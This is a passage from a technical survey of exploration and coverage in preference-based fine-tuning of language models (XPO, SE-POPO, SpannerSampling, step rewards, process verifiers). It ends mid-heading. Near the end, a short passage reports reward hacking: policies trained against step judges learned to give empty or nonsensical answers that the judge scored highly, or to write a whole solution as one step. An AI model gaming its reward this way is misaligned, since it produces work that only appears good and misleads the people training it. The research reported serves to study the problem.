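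This is a form of optimism, the principle of acting on the most favourable view of the rewards that still fits the data. If that view is right, the learner gets a high reward. If it is wrong, trying it out produces the data that correct it. The connection to XPO comes from rearranging the formula for π*_β. For every response y,

β log Z(x) = r(x, y) − β log(π*_β(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))

and β log Z(x) is the best possible value of the KL-regularised objective on prompt x. With a candidate policy π in place of π*_β, the right-hand side becomes an estimate of that best value. The true reward of a given y′ doesn't depend on π, so a lower log π(y′ | x) means a higher estimate. Among policies that fit the labels about equally well, XPO therefore selects one with a high estimated value.

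In the earlier two-response example, the better response has a starting probability of e^−10 and β = 0.05. Online DPO stays at π_ref because every policy fits a pair of identical responses equally well. XPO breaks this tie with its added term. If the policy class limits implied reward gaps to 1, that term is lowest when the rare response has an implied reward 1 higher than the common one. The next policy then gives the rare response 99.995% of the time, and the second round compares it with a common response from π_ref.

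Now suppose the rare response is worse by 1, and the learner must choose between a policy with a gap of +1 (the optimistic policy) and one with a gap of −1 (the correct policy). The rare response loses 73% of its comparisons, and each comparison adds, on average, 0.46 more to the optimistic policy's DPO loss than to the correct policy's. The bonus favours the optimistic policy by about 10α per round. If α is well below 0.046, the labels' effect on the loss outweighs the bonus, and the learner retries the bad response in only about 22α of all rounds, or 2% at α = 0.001.

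The second response comes from π_ref because drawing both from the current policy can stop exploration, as an earlier section explained. Using π_ref also gives the bonus a fixed baseline, since the added term always lowers the probability of responses drawn from the same distribution. The guarantee also holds for any other fixed sampler and for some that change, such as a uniform mixture of all past policies.

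### Coverability in place of coverage

The main theorem for XPO assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, that rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and that the policy class Π contains π*_β. It also assumes that |log(π/π_ref)| never exceeds V_max/β for any policy in the class. With a suitable α, the best of the policies from T rounds satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π̂) ≲ (V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max) · √(C_cov(Π) · log(|Π|T/δ) · log² T / T)

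The theorem's guarantee depends on coverability, C_cov(Π), instead of the starting model's coverage. Coverability is the coverage that the best possible sampling distribution would give. The guarantee also has no factor of exp(1/β), so Xie and colleagues point out that β can shrink as T grows, which turns the theorem into a guarantee about plain reward.

In the two-response example, coverability is at most 2. With V_max = R_max = 1 and a target error of 0.1, the bound requires about 44,000 rounds for any β, ignoring constants and logarithms. At β = 0.05, passive sampling from π_ref would find the good response sooner, after about 11,000 pairs. At β = 0.02, a response with starting probability e^−25 is just as worthwhile, but passive sampling would take about 36 billion pairs to find it.

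Coverability can still be enormous for a language model. For a class containing every policy, coverability would equal the number of possible responses, about 10^470 in the earlier calculation, so the theorem is useful only for classes whose policies overlap or share structure. When policies are built from d known features and rewards are numerical, Foster and colleagues give XPO's feedback requirement as about d²/ε², regardless of how many responses exist.

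The proof has three parts. Let e(x, y) be the error in the reward that a policy π implies, β log(π/π_ref) − r.

1. For any policy π, the shortfall splits exactly into

J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π) = β · E_ref(log π − log π*_β) + E_π(e) − E_ref(e)

The first term is negative when π gives the starting model's responses less probability than π*_β does. An optimistic policy can therefore have a large shortfall only if its implied rewards are inaccurate.

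2. The labels limit these errors on responses from earlier policies, while the formula needs them on responses from the current one. Coverability connects the two. The highest probabilities that policies in the class give to each response add up to only C_cov(Π), so the learner can't keep moving large amounts of probability to responses it has never tried.

3. Setting π = π*_β makes both the first term and the reward errors zero. The policy that minimises the XPO loss must do about as well, apart from sampling noise, and the choice of α balances the two sources of error.

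The theorem assumes that the learner finds the minimiser, which can be difficult. The added term makes the loss non-convex even for policies with fixed features, and Xie and colleagues expect the optimisation to get harder as β falls. Training also starts at π_ref, where the added term is at its maximum and its average slope is zero, because no other policy gives π_ref's responses a higher average log-probability. In the two-response example, the term's initial slope with respect to the rare response's log-odds is about 0.00005α, so gradient descent would barely move, even though the exact minimiser switches to the rare response.

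### Three rounds on a chat model

Xie and colleagues tested the bonus on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model after supervised fine-tuning. In each of three rounds, they sampled a large batch of response pairs and used a preference model to label them. The baseline was the same procedure with α = 0.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-adjusted) | Arena-Hard | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
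| Starting model | 9.1 | 9.4 | 73.5 |
| DPO, round 1 | 23.3 | 19.2 | 77.8 |
| DPO, round 3 | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9 |
| XPO, round 1 | 22.1 | 18.7 | 76.6 |
| XPO, round 3 | 29.4 | 27.2 | 76.0 |

XPO finished about two points ahead on both chat benchmarks and three points ahead in mathematics. But runs with different random seeds can differ by three to four points on the chat benchmarks, so these gains could be noise. The experiment also drew both responses from the current policy, so it tests the bonus without the sampler that the theorem requires.

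A simpler form of exploration did about as well. Another group trained a model in a similar way, forming each pair from the best and worst of eight responses. The model scored 31.7 on AlpacaEval, 23.1 on Arena-Hard and 78.6 in mathematics, but its training used four times as many generated responses.

### When one response nearly always wins

XPO's error bound contains a factor of e^(2R_max), so the number of rounds needed to guarantee a given error grows with e^(4R_max). That factor is about 55 when rewards span a range of 1 and 485 million when they span 5. Large ranges occur, for example, when a question has one correct answer, because a correct response should beat a wrong one nearly every time, which requires a large reward gap in the Bradley-Terry model.

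*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the factor to the flat ends of the logistic function. Suppose two responses have rewards 8 and 9 higher than a typical response from π_ref. They beat it 99.97% and 99.99% of the time. In 10,000 comparisons each, the worse one loses about three times and the better one about once, which is weak evidence of a difference. But if an annotator compares the two directly, the better one wins 73% of the time. Comparisons with responses drawn from π_ref, which XPO uses, therefore become less informative as the policy improves.

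The SE-POPO method replaces the fixed sampler with one that is updated in stages. During each stage, a frozen policy draws the second response while the learner trains against it. The learner's policy at the end of the stage becomes the sampler for the next. SE-POPO also replaces XPO's bonus with the average win rate over the frozen sampler, computed from the policy's own implied rewards. The learner maximises the DPO log-likelihood plus α times this win rate.

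The proof relies on a conversion from win rates to rewards. Suppose y has a reward at most 1 higher than the sampler's response y′, and y* is the best response. Then

r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20 · R_max · (P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′))

A small difference in win rate thus implies a small difference in reward, and the factor relating the two grows only in proportion to R_max. Improving the sampler keeps comparisons in the range where this holds, so the number of samples needed grows polynomially with the reward range. This answers a question Xie and colleagues left open. Freezing the sampler within each stage also keeps it from following every mistake the current policy makes.

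### Choosing the samples in advance

With a bonus, the learner finds informative responses gradually. But if the learner already knows the features of every response, it can calculate which comparisons it needs before training starts. Kim and colleagues do this with optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics for choosing measurements that minimize worst-case uncertainty.

If each of the responses A, B and C in the running example has its own feature, the relative uncertainty about a response's feature is 1/p − 1, where p is the probability of sampling that response. For C, this is 999 when the samples come from π_ref. The optimal design samples all three responses equally often, which lowers the uncertainty to 2 for each. If the only feature is instead the reward, the optimal design samples A and C half the time each, because the two extremes give the most precise estimate of the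 slope.

The algorithm first calculates a design of this kind for every prompt. It then subtracts each prompt's average features under its design and calculates a second design over all prompts and responses together. It uses the second design only to decide how often to use each prompt. Training takes two rounds of DPO, and in each round half the pairs come from the current policy and half from the design.

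The design's half of the first round makes the first estimate accurate enough for the resulting policy to cover π*_β well. Samples from that policy then make the second estimate accurate on the responses that matter. To bring the error to ε, each round needs about

d · R²/ε²

pairs, where R is the largest distance between the starting weights and the target weights. This assumes bounded rewards and an ε no larger than about 1/d. The formula contains neither the coverage coefficient C nor the assumption that features vary in every direction under π*_β. With R = 14 and ε = 0.1, the earlier formula for on-policy DPO gave about 5.9 million pairs, nearly all because of C. With ten features, this one gives about 200,000 per round. The two formulas drop different factors and measure error differently, so the absence of C matters more than the exact ratio.

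Standard convex optimisation can approximate a design efficiently when the candidates can be listed, but a prompt's 10^470 possible responses are too many to list. The algorithm also needs a separate design for every prompt, and Kim and colleagues leave open whether it can avoid this. Their language model experiments didn't include this sampler.

### Counting draws separately from labels

XPO and the design both reduce the number of labels by assuming that a difficult computation is already done. Foster and colleagues make that cost measurable. They work with numerical rewards and policies of the form

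π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(θ·φ(x, y)/β)

At the start, the learner doesn't know the features φ or the probabilities under π_ref. To get a response, it must query a sampling oracle. The weak oracle takes a prompt and returns a response drawn from π_ref, along with its features. The strong oracle also accepts weights θ and draws from π_θ. T_data is the number of feedback queries, and T_comp is the number of oracle queries. Since each draw takes time, a lower bound on T_comp is also a lower bound on running time.

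Their first theorem considers algorithms that must work on every problem with a reward range of 1, at most Y possible responses, and a coverage coefficient for π*_β of at most C. Every such algorithm either uses at least Y/8 feedback queries, which amounts to trying a fixed share of all responses, or needs at least

T_comp ≳ min( e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C )

draws. The strong oracle doesn't help, and neither does optimism. With at least 1/β³ features, the first cap no longer matters.

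| β | Cap e^(1/(2β)) | Features needed for this cap to apply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 148 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 8,000 |
| 0.02 | 72 billion | 125,000 |

The proof hides one good response, y*, among Y − 1 candidates. π_ref produces y* with a small probability, the larger of 1/C and e^(−1/(2β)), and otherwise produces a useless response with reward 0 and features all equal to zero. The features of y* form a random vector of length 1, which is also the correct weight vector θ*. The learner has three ways to find y*.

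- It can guess and request feedback. Each guess is right with probability 1/(Y − 1).
- It can draw from π_ref until y* appears, which takes about C draws, or e^(1/(2β)) if that is smaller.
- It can guess weights θ and draw from π_θ. This multiplies the odds of y* by exp(θ·θ*/β), which helps by more than a factor of e only if θ·θ* exceeds β. Two random directions in d dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a guess achieves this with probability at most e^(−β²d/2).

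Until one of these attempts succeeds, every query returns the useless response or a reward of 0, and the learner doesn't know where y* is. Its final policy then produces y* with only a tiny probability on average. The optimal policy has an objective value of at least 1/2, so the learner's policy usually falls short of it by more than 1/4.

When C is below the cap, the best response in this construction has a starting probability of 1/C, so no algorithm can do much better than drawing samples until it appears. The construction has only one prompt, though, which excludes learners that reword the request to make the response more likely. The learner also gets features from the oracle, but not probabilities. Foster and colleagues note that log-probabilities might give a learner more information and make a lower bound harder to prove.

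### Drawing many responses and labelling few

SpannerSampling, the algorithm that Foster and colleagues propose, uses many draws from the model but little feedback. It has a collection phase followed by repeated rounds of fitting and sampling.

1. **Collect new directions.** For each prompt, draw many pairs from π_ref and calculate the difference between the two responses' features. If earlier labelled pairs already cover that direction, discard the pair without requesting feedback. Otherwise, request both rewards, store the pair and move on to the next prompt.
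2. **Fit the rewards.** Choose the weights θ that best predict the observed reward differences, using least squares on all stored data.
3. **Truncate uncertain rewards.** Draw one response, y₂, from π_ref. Score every other response by its estimated advantage over y₂ if the collected pairs cover the difference in their features. If they don't, set the score to zero.
4. **Sample by rejection.** Draw candidates from π_ref and accept each with a probability proportional to exp(score/β). Request the rewards of the accepted response and y₂, add them to the data and return to step 2.

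The test in step 1 uses the matrix Σ, which adds up the feature differences of the stored pairs. With one feature and differences of 1, the uncertainty after n pairs is about 1/√n. At a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm stops collecting feedback in that direction after about 100 pairs. In the running example, only one pair in 500 from π_ref contains C, so getting 100 such pairs requires drawing about 50,000. Since the algorithm soon discards further comparisons of A with B, it needs feedback on only a few hundred of the drawn pairs.

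After the collection phase, the chance that π*_β produces a response in an uncovered direction is at most about

poly(d, 1/ν)/(number of prompts) + C/(pairs drawn per prompt)

where ν is the uncertainty threshold and C is again the single-policy coverage of π*_β. Poor coverage therefore requires more draws per prompt, but the number of stored pairs stays below a limit that depends only on d and ν.

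Truncation keeps the computation in step 4 manageable. It gives no bonus for novelty, which may seem odd in an exploratory algorithm. The threshold ensures that scores in covered directions are accurate to within about β, so exp(score/β) is off by at most a constant factor. The policy's largest probability ratio to π_ref then stays close to that of π*_β on most prompts. Without truncation, a wrong score for a rare response could make the ratio far larger, and rejection sampling would take correspondingly longer.

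With d features and target error ε, the two totals are, up to logarithms,

T_data: R_max² · d² / (β · min(ε, β))

T_comp: C · (R_max²/β²) · T_data²

Coverage appears only in the number of draws, to the first power, as in the lower bound. The other factors in T_comp may be larger than necessary. The table uses R_max = 1, d = 10 and ε = 0.05. Its second column uses the largest possible coverage coefficient for the given β.

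| | β = 0.1, C = 586 | β = 0.05, C = 485 million |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback for SpannerSampling | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Worst-case lower bound on feedback for online DPO | 586 | 485 million |
| Draws for SpannerSampling | 2 × 10^13 | 3 × 10^20 |

In the first column, these bounds don't show that SpannerSampling uses less feedback than online DPO. In the second, it uses at least 12,000 times less feedback in the worst case, but the number of draws is impractically large. These totals omit constants, which are also large in the proof. With the published settings, C = 586 and 1,000 sampling rounds, producing a single response takes about 1.1 million draws to estimate a normalising constant and about 35,000 more to find an acceptable response. A practical version could surely use fewer.

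The settings also require an estimate of C, which a developer wouldn't know in advance. Even after training, the final policy selects among samples from π_ref, so each answer takes a number of draws proportional to C.

Pairwise labels only require replacing least squares with a logistic loss in step 2, but the amount of feedback needed increases by a factor exponential in R_max, as it does for XPO.

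### Why a better loss may not be enough

An alternative to rejection sampling would be to train the policy itself to produce informative responses. Foster and colleagues call exploration proper if every response that receives feedback is drawn from some policy π_θ in the trained class. Online DPO and XPO are proper, as is any method that changes only the loss. SpannerSampling is improper because it decides whether to request feedback after drawing a pair, and because truncation takes its sampling policies outside the class.

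They prove that no proper method can always keep feedback polynomial in d, 1/β, 1/ε and 1/δ while keeping draws and running time polynomial in d, e^(1/β), 1/ε and 1/δ. But SpannerSampling meets both requirements, because C never exceeds e^(1/β) when R_max = 1. The proof assumes the randomised exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables, even for algorithms that make random choices.

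The proof turns a hard logic problem into an exploration problem. The logic problem is to find an assignment of values to variables that satisfies as many clauses as possible, where each clause requires several variables to have particular values. Each clause becomes a response, and each assignment becomes a setting of the weights θ. A policy π_θ almost always gives a useless response unless θ satisfies many clauses. To draw an informative response, a proper method must first find such a θ, which means approximately solving the logic problem. SpannerSampling avoids this search by drawing a great many responses from π_ref, without collecting feedback on the useless ones.

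XPO's theorem assumes a minimiser that may be hard to find, and this result explains why XPO can use labels efficiently but still be inefficient to run. But the result covers only the worst case. Gradient descent on an exploratory loss might work well on ordinary problems, and the result doesn't estimate how often it fails.

### From fixed features to full networks

A linear softmax policy resembles a language model in which training changes only the last layer. Foster and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning larger parts of a network can behave similarly, as if the features stayed nearly fixed. The lower bounds matter for richer models too, because a method that works for every network must also work in this simple case. SpannerSampling is harder to extend because its test for new directions relies on a fixed list of features. Foster and colleagues expect it to carry over to other well-behaved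 classes but don't know how to adapt it to transformers.

The policies in the theory reweight whole responses, but a language model chooses one token at a time. Even with fixed features, a model that can adjust only the last layer at each step generally can't represent the reweighted distribution exactly. SpannerSampling avoids this problem by drawing only from π_ref and applying the reweighting afterwards. If each of H token positions has its own d features, though, the feedback bound grows by a factor of H², or 10,000 for a response of 100 tokens. Exploring one token or one step at a time can reduce the number of draws further, under assumptions that the next section examines.

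Recent methods apply the linear theory's measure of uncertainty to full networks. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) object that earlier bonuses average over responses from the current policy, which is hard to do reliably with limited data. A few unlucky labels can then make the policy abandon a promising kind of response too early. Their method, DEPO, runs each response through a frozen copy of the model, averages the last layer's internal values over the response's tokens and compresses the result into a shorter vector. It then uses a matrix like Σ to measure how poorly past comparisons cover the difference between two such vectors, and adds this uncertainty to the implied reward as a bonus.

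In the practical version, the bonus applies only to pairs that the learner has already drawn. The uncertainty is inside a logistic function, which is steepest at zero, so it strengthens the push towards an uncertain response that training has made much rarer, but weakens the push if the response has already become more common. This fits the aim of keeping responses from being rejected too early. The bonus can reach a response that has never appeared only through features that response shares with others.

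The confidence width in DEPO's theory contains a factor that grows exponentially with the reward scale and is about 150 at a scale of 5. The practical version replaces this width with an estimate from past data. The regret analysis also assumes that in every round the sampled pairs vary by at least a fixed amount in every feature direction. If a rare response has a feature of its own, that amount can be at most roughly the response's probability, so the assumption is a form of coverage condition.

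The design of the bonus is also unsettled. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that the usual bonus can fail to be optimistic when training includes a KL penalty or another penalty from a wider family. The paper argues that a bonus should raise probability most where the learner has little data, whereas one tied to high estimated reward can favour responses that already look good. It proposes a bonus that meets this criterion.

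## Does feedback on partial responses reduce the coverage needed?

The lower bound on draws in the last section applies to learners that generate whole responses, and whole-response coverage can get exponentially worse with length. A response's probability is a product over its tokens, so the ratio of its probabilities under two policies is also a product. If the target policy makes each of 20 tokens twice as likely as π_ref does, the ratio for the whole response is 2^20, or about one million. For 100 tokens, it is about 10^30.

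Suppose a prompt has one correct answer of 20 tokens, and π_ref gives the right next token half the time after every correct beginning. A learner that draws complete answers finds the correct one about once in a million tries. If a judge instead checks each token as the model produces it, and the learner can keep a correct beginning and redraw only the next token, it needs two draws per token on average, or 40 token draws in all. This reduction requires both feedback on partial responses and the ability to continue from them.

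### Returning to a partial response

Theorists call the second ability a reset, meaning that the learner returns to a partial response it generated earlier and draws a new continuation. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (Rege, 2026) isolates the effect of resets with a task in which the learner must identify a hidden path of H tokens. Along the path, the model gives the correct next token probability p, which is somewhat higher than the probability of any alternative. After one wrong token, all continuations are equally likely.

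Without resets, telling apart two paths that differ only in their last token takes at least 1/(3p^(H−1)) responses, because only a response that follows the path almost to its end carries any information about the difference. Access to the model's full next-token probabilities along each generated response doesn't help. With resets, the learner draws the next token many times from the partial path it has found so far, adds the most frequent one to the path and repeats the process. For two possible tokens, p = 0.6 and H = 50, the lower bound without resets is about 25 billion responses. With resets, 17,300 next-token draws are enough to find the path with 95% probability. The learner needs no judge here because the model already gives the right token a slightly higher probability. Rege also proves an exponential gap of this kind for the KL-regularised objective with rewards on complete responses.

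Foster and colleagues use resets in a multi-turn version of SpannerSampling. Its cost depends on a token-level coverage coefficient:

C_cond = max over x, h and a₁…a_h of π*_β(a_h | x, a₁…a_(h−1)) / π_ref(a_h | x, a₁…a_(h−1))

In the 20-token example this is at most 2, and it stays at most 2 however long the answer is.

The algorithm works backwards from the last position. At each position it fits a softmax policy for the next token, and it collects a set of informative partial responses from which it can estimate the policy's weights reliably. Like SpannerSampling, it draws only from π_ref, and it needs rewards only for complete responses. With d features per position, weight vectors of length at most B, target error ε and failure probability δ, the totals are

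feedback queries: poly(d, H, B, 1/ε, log(1/δ))

next-token draws: poly(C_cond, number of feedback queries)

Neither bound depends on whole-response coverage. A "token" can be a longer step, such as a lemma in a proof, because the bounds don't depend on the number of possible steps. Foster and colleagues describe the theorem as a proof of concept, since its polynomial factors are much worse than those of SpannerSampling.

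The result rests on an assumption about the optimal policy. At every position, π*_β must have the form π_ref · exp(θ_h·φ_h/β), up to normalisation, where φ_h lists the features of the partial response. In general, the probability of the next token under π*_β is proportional to its probability under π_ref times exp(Q/β), where

Q(x, a₁…a_h) = β log E_ref[exp(r/β) | x, a₁…a_h]

Q is the regularised value of the partial response. It averages over all the ways π_ref might finish the response, so it is generally not a weighted sum of features, even when the reward is. If Q is such a sum, apart from a term shared by all candidates for the next token, the learner can apply what it learns about a few partial responses to the rest. Rewards on complete responses can then be enough, without feedback on partial ones.

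### Which prompts final-answer rewards can improve

Under a weaker assumption, learning from final-answer rewards faces an exponential barrier. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study prompts that each have a single correct response of N tokens from a vocabulary of k. They assume that, under some weight vector of length 1, the correct next token scores at least γ higher than any alternative. This needs to hold only when the response so far is correct, whereas Foster and colleagues need their linear form to hold after incorrect partial responses too. The reward is 1 for the correct response and 0 for every other.

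Their variant of REINFORCE updates the model only on correct responses. On prompts that the starting model answers correctly with probability at least α, it reaches an expected error of ε after about

(1/α + 1/ε)/γ²

reward queries, ignoring logarithms. For each training prompt, the learner first tries its current policy. If the answer is wrong, it draws up to about 1/α more, half of them from the starting model and half uniformly at random. The margin γ limits the number of prompts that need this search to about 1/γ², so the searches cost about 1/(αγ²) queries in total. With γ = 0.1, α = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 110,000. A simpler version that makes one query per prompt has a bound of 1/(αεγ²), or 10 million.

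Real prompts differ in difficulty. To bound the error over all of them, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the likelihood quantile of the starting model:

LQ(ε) = the largest α for which at most a fraction ε of prompts have a correct-answer probability below α

This is the inverse of the coverage profile that Chen and colleagues use, for a target policy that always answers correctly. (The paper's definition treats ties slightly differently.) Suppose the starting model answers correctly one time in ten on 90% of prompts, one time in a thousand on 9%, and no more often than random typing would on the last 1%.

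| Acceptable error ε | LQ(ε) | Tries per search |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 10 |
| 5% | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 0.5% | k^(−N) | k^N |

The query bound for the whole distribution is the earlier bound with LQ(ε) in place of α. The learner can reach an error of 5% because it can ignore the 1% of prompts that are practically unsolvable. An error of 0.5% requires solving some of those prompts, and with k = 32 and N = 128, k^N is about 5 × 10^192.

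Final-answer rewards barely help with this search, because a reward of 0 rules out only the wrong answer that received it. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that in the worst case every algorithm with access to the starting model needs about 1/(LQ(ε)γ²) queries. As in the lower bound for online DPO, nothing the model learns from easier prompts transfers in this worst case.

Better pretraining doesn't remove the barrier either. With fewer than about 1/(γ²ε) labelled examples, any pretraining method can end up with a likelihood quantile of k^(−N) at error ε. With many more examples, ordinary supervised training already reduces the error to about ε. So in the worst case, final-answer rewards can do little to improve the average error.

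### What step rewards change

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu then give the learner a reward after each token, equal to 1 if everything so far matches the correct response. When the current policy answers wrongly, the learner builds the correct answer one token at a time. It draws candidates for the next token until one earns a reward, keeps that token and continues from there. The number of queries falls to about

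N · min(1/LQ_token(ε), k)/γ² + 1/(γ²ε)

The token-level likelihood quantile, LQ_token, uses the lowest next-token probability along the correct response instead of the probability of the whole response. In the 20-token example, this raises the relevant probability from one in a million to one half. For a vocabulary of k tokens and responses of N tokens, the search takes about Nk tries instead of k^N, even if the starting model is useless. That is 4,096 tries for k = 32 and N = 128, and 5 million instead of 10^470 for k = 50,000 and N = 100.

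A controlled experiment shows the same contrast. The prompts came from 32 clusters, and each correct response had 128 tokens from a vocabulary of 32. After 1,000 steps of supervised training, the model's probability of a correct response was below 10^−12 at the centres of four clusters. Policy gradient training then ran for 4,000 steps, using 1,024 responses per step.

| | Final-answer rewards | Step rewards |
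|---|---|---|
| Correct-answer probability at the four centres | stayed near 0 | rose |
| Test error | levelled off | kept falling |

The four clusters received about 512,000 responses in total. At the starting probabilities, the expected number of correct responses among these is less than one millionth. The learner generated whole responses without resets, so the step rewards alone account for the difference. A response that begins with five correct tokens earns credit for those five, which makes later responses more likely to reach the sixth position without an error.

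The theorem and the experiment both assume one correct response per prompt and step rewards that are never wrong. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu leave open how to learn such rewards and how to handle noisy responses.

### Deriving step labels from final results

Step labels are expensive, so developers often try to derive them from final results. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that, for offline data, this increases the amount of data needed only by factors polynomial in the number of steps. A learner can fit step rewards whose sum predicts the final result, and the errors stay bounded if the data cover each combination of state and action. They also extend the result to Bradley-Terry preferences between complete responses and to DPO, where the bound includes the usual factor exponential in the reward range.

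In robotics, many paths lead to the same state, so this kind of coverage can be exponentially better than coverage of whole paths. But for a language model that writes one token at a time, the state is the entire text so far. The model must write all the earlier tokens of a particular response to reach the last one, so the ratio in the 20-token example is again 2^20, even though C_cond is 2. As Jia and colleagues acknowledge, their coefficient then essentially reduces to whole-response coverage. Their result also concerns the amount of labelled data, while the barrier that Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove concerns the number of queries, including queries to a learned reward model.

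Another approach is to complete a partial response many times and measure how often the result is correct. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes how Math-Shepherd scores each step by the fraction of sampled continuations that reach the reference answer. Jia and colleagues prove that adding up such success rates as rewards can favour the wrong policy. The advantage, which is the change in expected final reward that a step causes, does work as a reward.

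A two-step example shows the difference. Suppose the model that finishes the responses chooses openings A and B equally often, so its expected reward at the start is 0.45.

| | Opening A | Opening B |
|---|---|---|
| Possible completions | all earn 0.7 | 20% earn 1, the rest 0 |
| Expected reward after the opening | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Reward of the best completion | 0.7 | 1 |
| Sum of expected rewards over both steps | 1.4 | 1.2 |
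| Sum of advantages over both steps | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The sum of the expected rewards favours A because it includes A's good prospects twice. The advantages add up to the final reward minus 0.45, so their total ranks complete responses correctly.

Either way, the labels depend on coverage, because the model must at least occasionally finish a good beginning correctly. In the 20-token example, a beginning with 14 correct tokens leads to the right answer once in 64 tries on average, so 64 continuations have a 63% chance of including a success. After six correct tokens, that chance falls to 0.4%, so a correct beginning almost always scores zero, as a wrong one does.

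A judge with its own knowledge can avoid this limit. In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ask a general model a yes-or-no question about each step of an agent's work and use its probability of "yes" as the credit for that step. They report that these scores identify useful steps even in failed attempts. If every attempt fails, final rewards alone provide no training signal. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a judge to write out its reasoning, label each step and predict the final result. Training rewards only the final prediction, on the theory that checking the steps helps the judge predict correctly.

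### Comparing unfinished responses

Preference training can use the same idea. A step-level pair is two candidate next steps after the same beginning, and the DPO loss applies only to those steps. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) describes an iterative version in which the current policy generates new step pairs in every round.

The gain in coverage is the same as before. In the 20-token example, half of all pairs of next tokens after a correct beginning contain one right and one wrong token, whereas only about two in a million pairs of complete answers contain a correct answer.

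In return, the judge has a harder job. Ideally, the labels would follow the Bradley-Terry model with Q as the reward. The formula for the next-token probabilities under π*_β implies that DPO on next tokens would then recover π*_β exactly, given enough data and a flexible enough policy. Q depends on how the response is likely to end, so the judge must predict that as well as spot mistakes. A clumsy step can still lead to a good answer, while a correct one may not. People may find it much easier to compare two finished essays or pieces of advice than their first paragraphs.

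As with complete responses, repeated comparisons average out random labelling errors but not systematic ones, which the theorems above don't cover.

### When the judge is wrong

Small errors can add up over a long response. If a judge approves the right step 95% of the time, independently at each step, a search that always follows the judge completes 20 steps without an error 36% of the time and 100 steps 0.6% of the time.

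Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, show that errors can also accumulate when the judge gives numerical estimates. They study a sampler that picks each next token with probability proportional to π_ref times the estimated value of the resulting partial response. With exact values, this reproduces the target policy, and the computation needed depends on token-level coverage. In one of their examples, a response may contain any mixture of the letters a and b, and the judge overrates every partial response that ends in a. If it overrates them by 10%, the sampler picks the letter a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This hardly matters over 20 letters, but over 10,000 the sampler writes about 5,238 a's, while the target policy averages 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50.

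In another example, the judge's estimates don't depend on the most recent token. Every estimate is within a factor of two of the true value, but all candidates for the next token get the same score, so the sampler behaves exactly like π_ref.

Rohatgi and colleagues fix both failures with backtracking. Their algorithm randomly either adds a token or deletes the last one, with probabilities that depend on the estimated values. It can therefore undo a bad choice even when the judge's verdict comes one token late. If every estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε_V of the true value and the final reward is exact, the algorithm needs about H² · (1 + ε_V)⁴ moves per attempt and about H attempts. Its output can then come as close to the target policy as desired. The work required for each move depends at most on token-level coverage. This result applies to generating responses from a fixed model, not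 to training one.

A bound on the judge's average error when scoring partial responses is enough for a weaker guarantee, but only if the average is over the target policy's responses. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a small average error over π_ref's responses isn't enough for any efficient algorithm. A judge with that error may still be wrong about the rare beginnings that lead to good answers, so the coverage requirement then applies to the judge instead of the policy.

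Step judges have done well at choosing among finished solutions. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found that a reward model trained on step labels selected the best of 500 mathematics solutions more reliably than one trained on final results. Finding the first mistake is harder, especially on difficult problems. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter judge trained on step labels scored 0.81 on school mathematics and 0.65 on the olympiad-level Omni-MATH set, where 1 is perfect. A general decision model without step training scored 9.2 points higher on Omni-MATH.

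The errors also tend to be overestimates. According to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), judges often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps. One reason is that the training data consist mostly of positive examples, since even failed solutions usually contain many correct steps before the first mistake.

Training a policy against such a judge can lead to reward hacking, which *Reward Under Attack* (2026) defines as exploiting spurious correlations to score highly without achieving the intended goal. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), one policy learned to give empty or nonsensical responses that its judge scored highly. Another, trained against a different judge, wrote its whole solution as one long step, so feedback on each step became feedback on the complete response.

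A safer use of a step judge is to choose where to restart, while the final answer still determines the reward. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), the model finds the first mistake in its own failed solution, samples several continuations from just before that point, and is trained only on those continuations.

Their theory compares this with restarting at random. Let p be the probability that a random restart lands at a point where a better next step would appreciably raise the expected reward. A judge that identifies such points perfectly reduces the samples per update by a factor of 1/p² and increases the guaranteed improvement by a factor of about 1/p. For p = 0.1, that means 100 times fewer samples per update and a guaranteed improvement about 10 times larger.

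On ten benchmarks, with the model as an imperfect judge, the method outperformed group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a standard algorithm that gives every token in a response the same credit. On coding problems, it learned two to three times as fast as GRPO. The results depended heavily on locating the mistake correctly, since continuations from error-free beginnings reached the right answer nearly twice as often as those from beginnings that still contained an error.

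## What do experiments on language models show?

The theorems so far suggest that a model training on its own samples will struggle with prompts to which it almost never gives a good response. Experimenters test this by checking whether trained models solve problems that their starting models could not. Most use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on code, then assigns a numerical reward. Any correct response is optimal on these tasks, so researchers can estimate how often a model produces an optimal response.

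### Estimating coverage with pass@k

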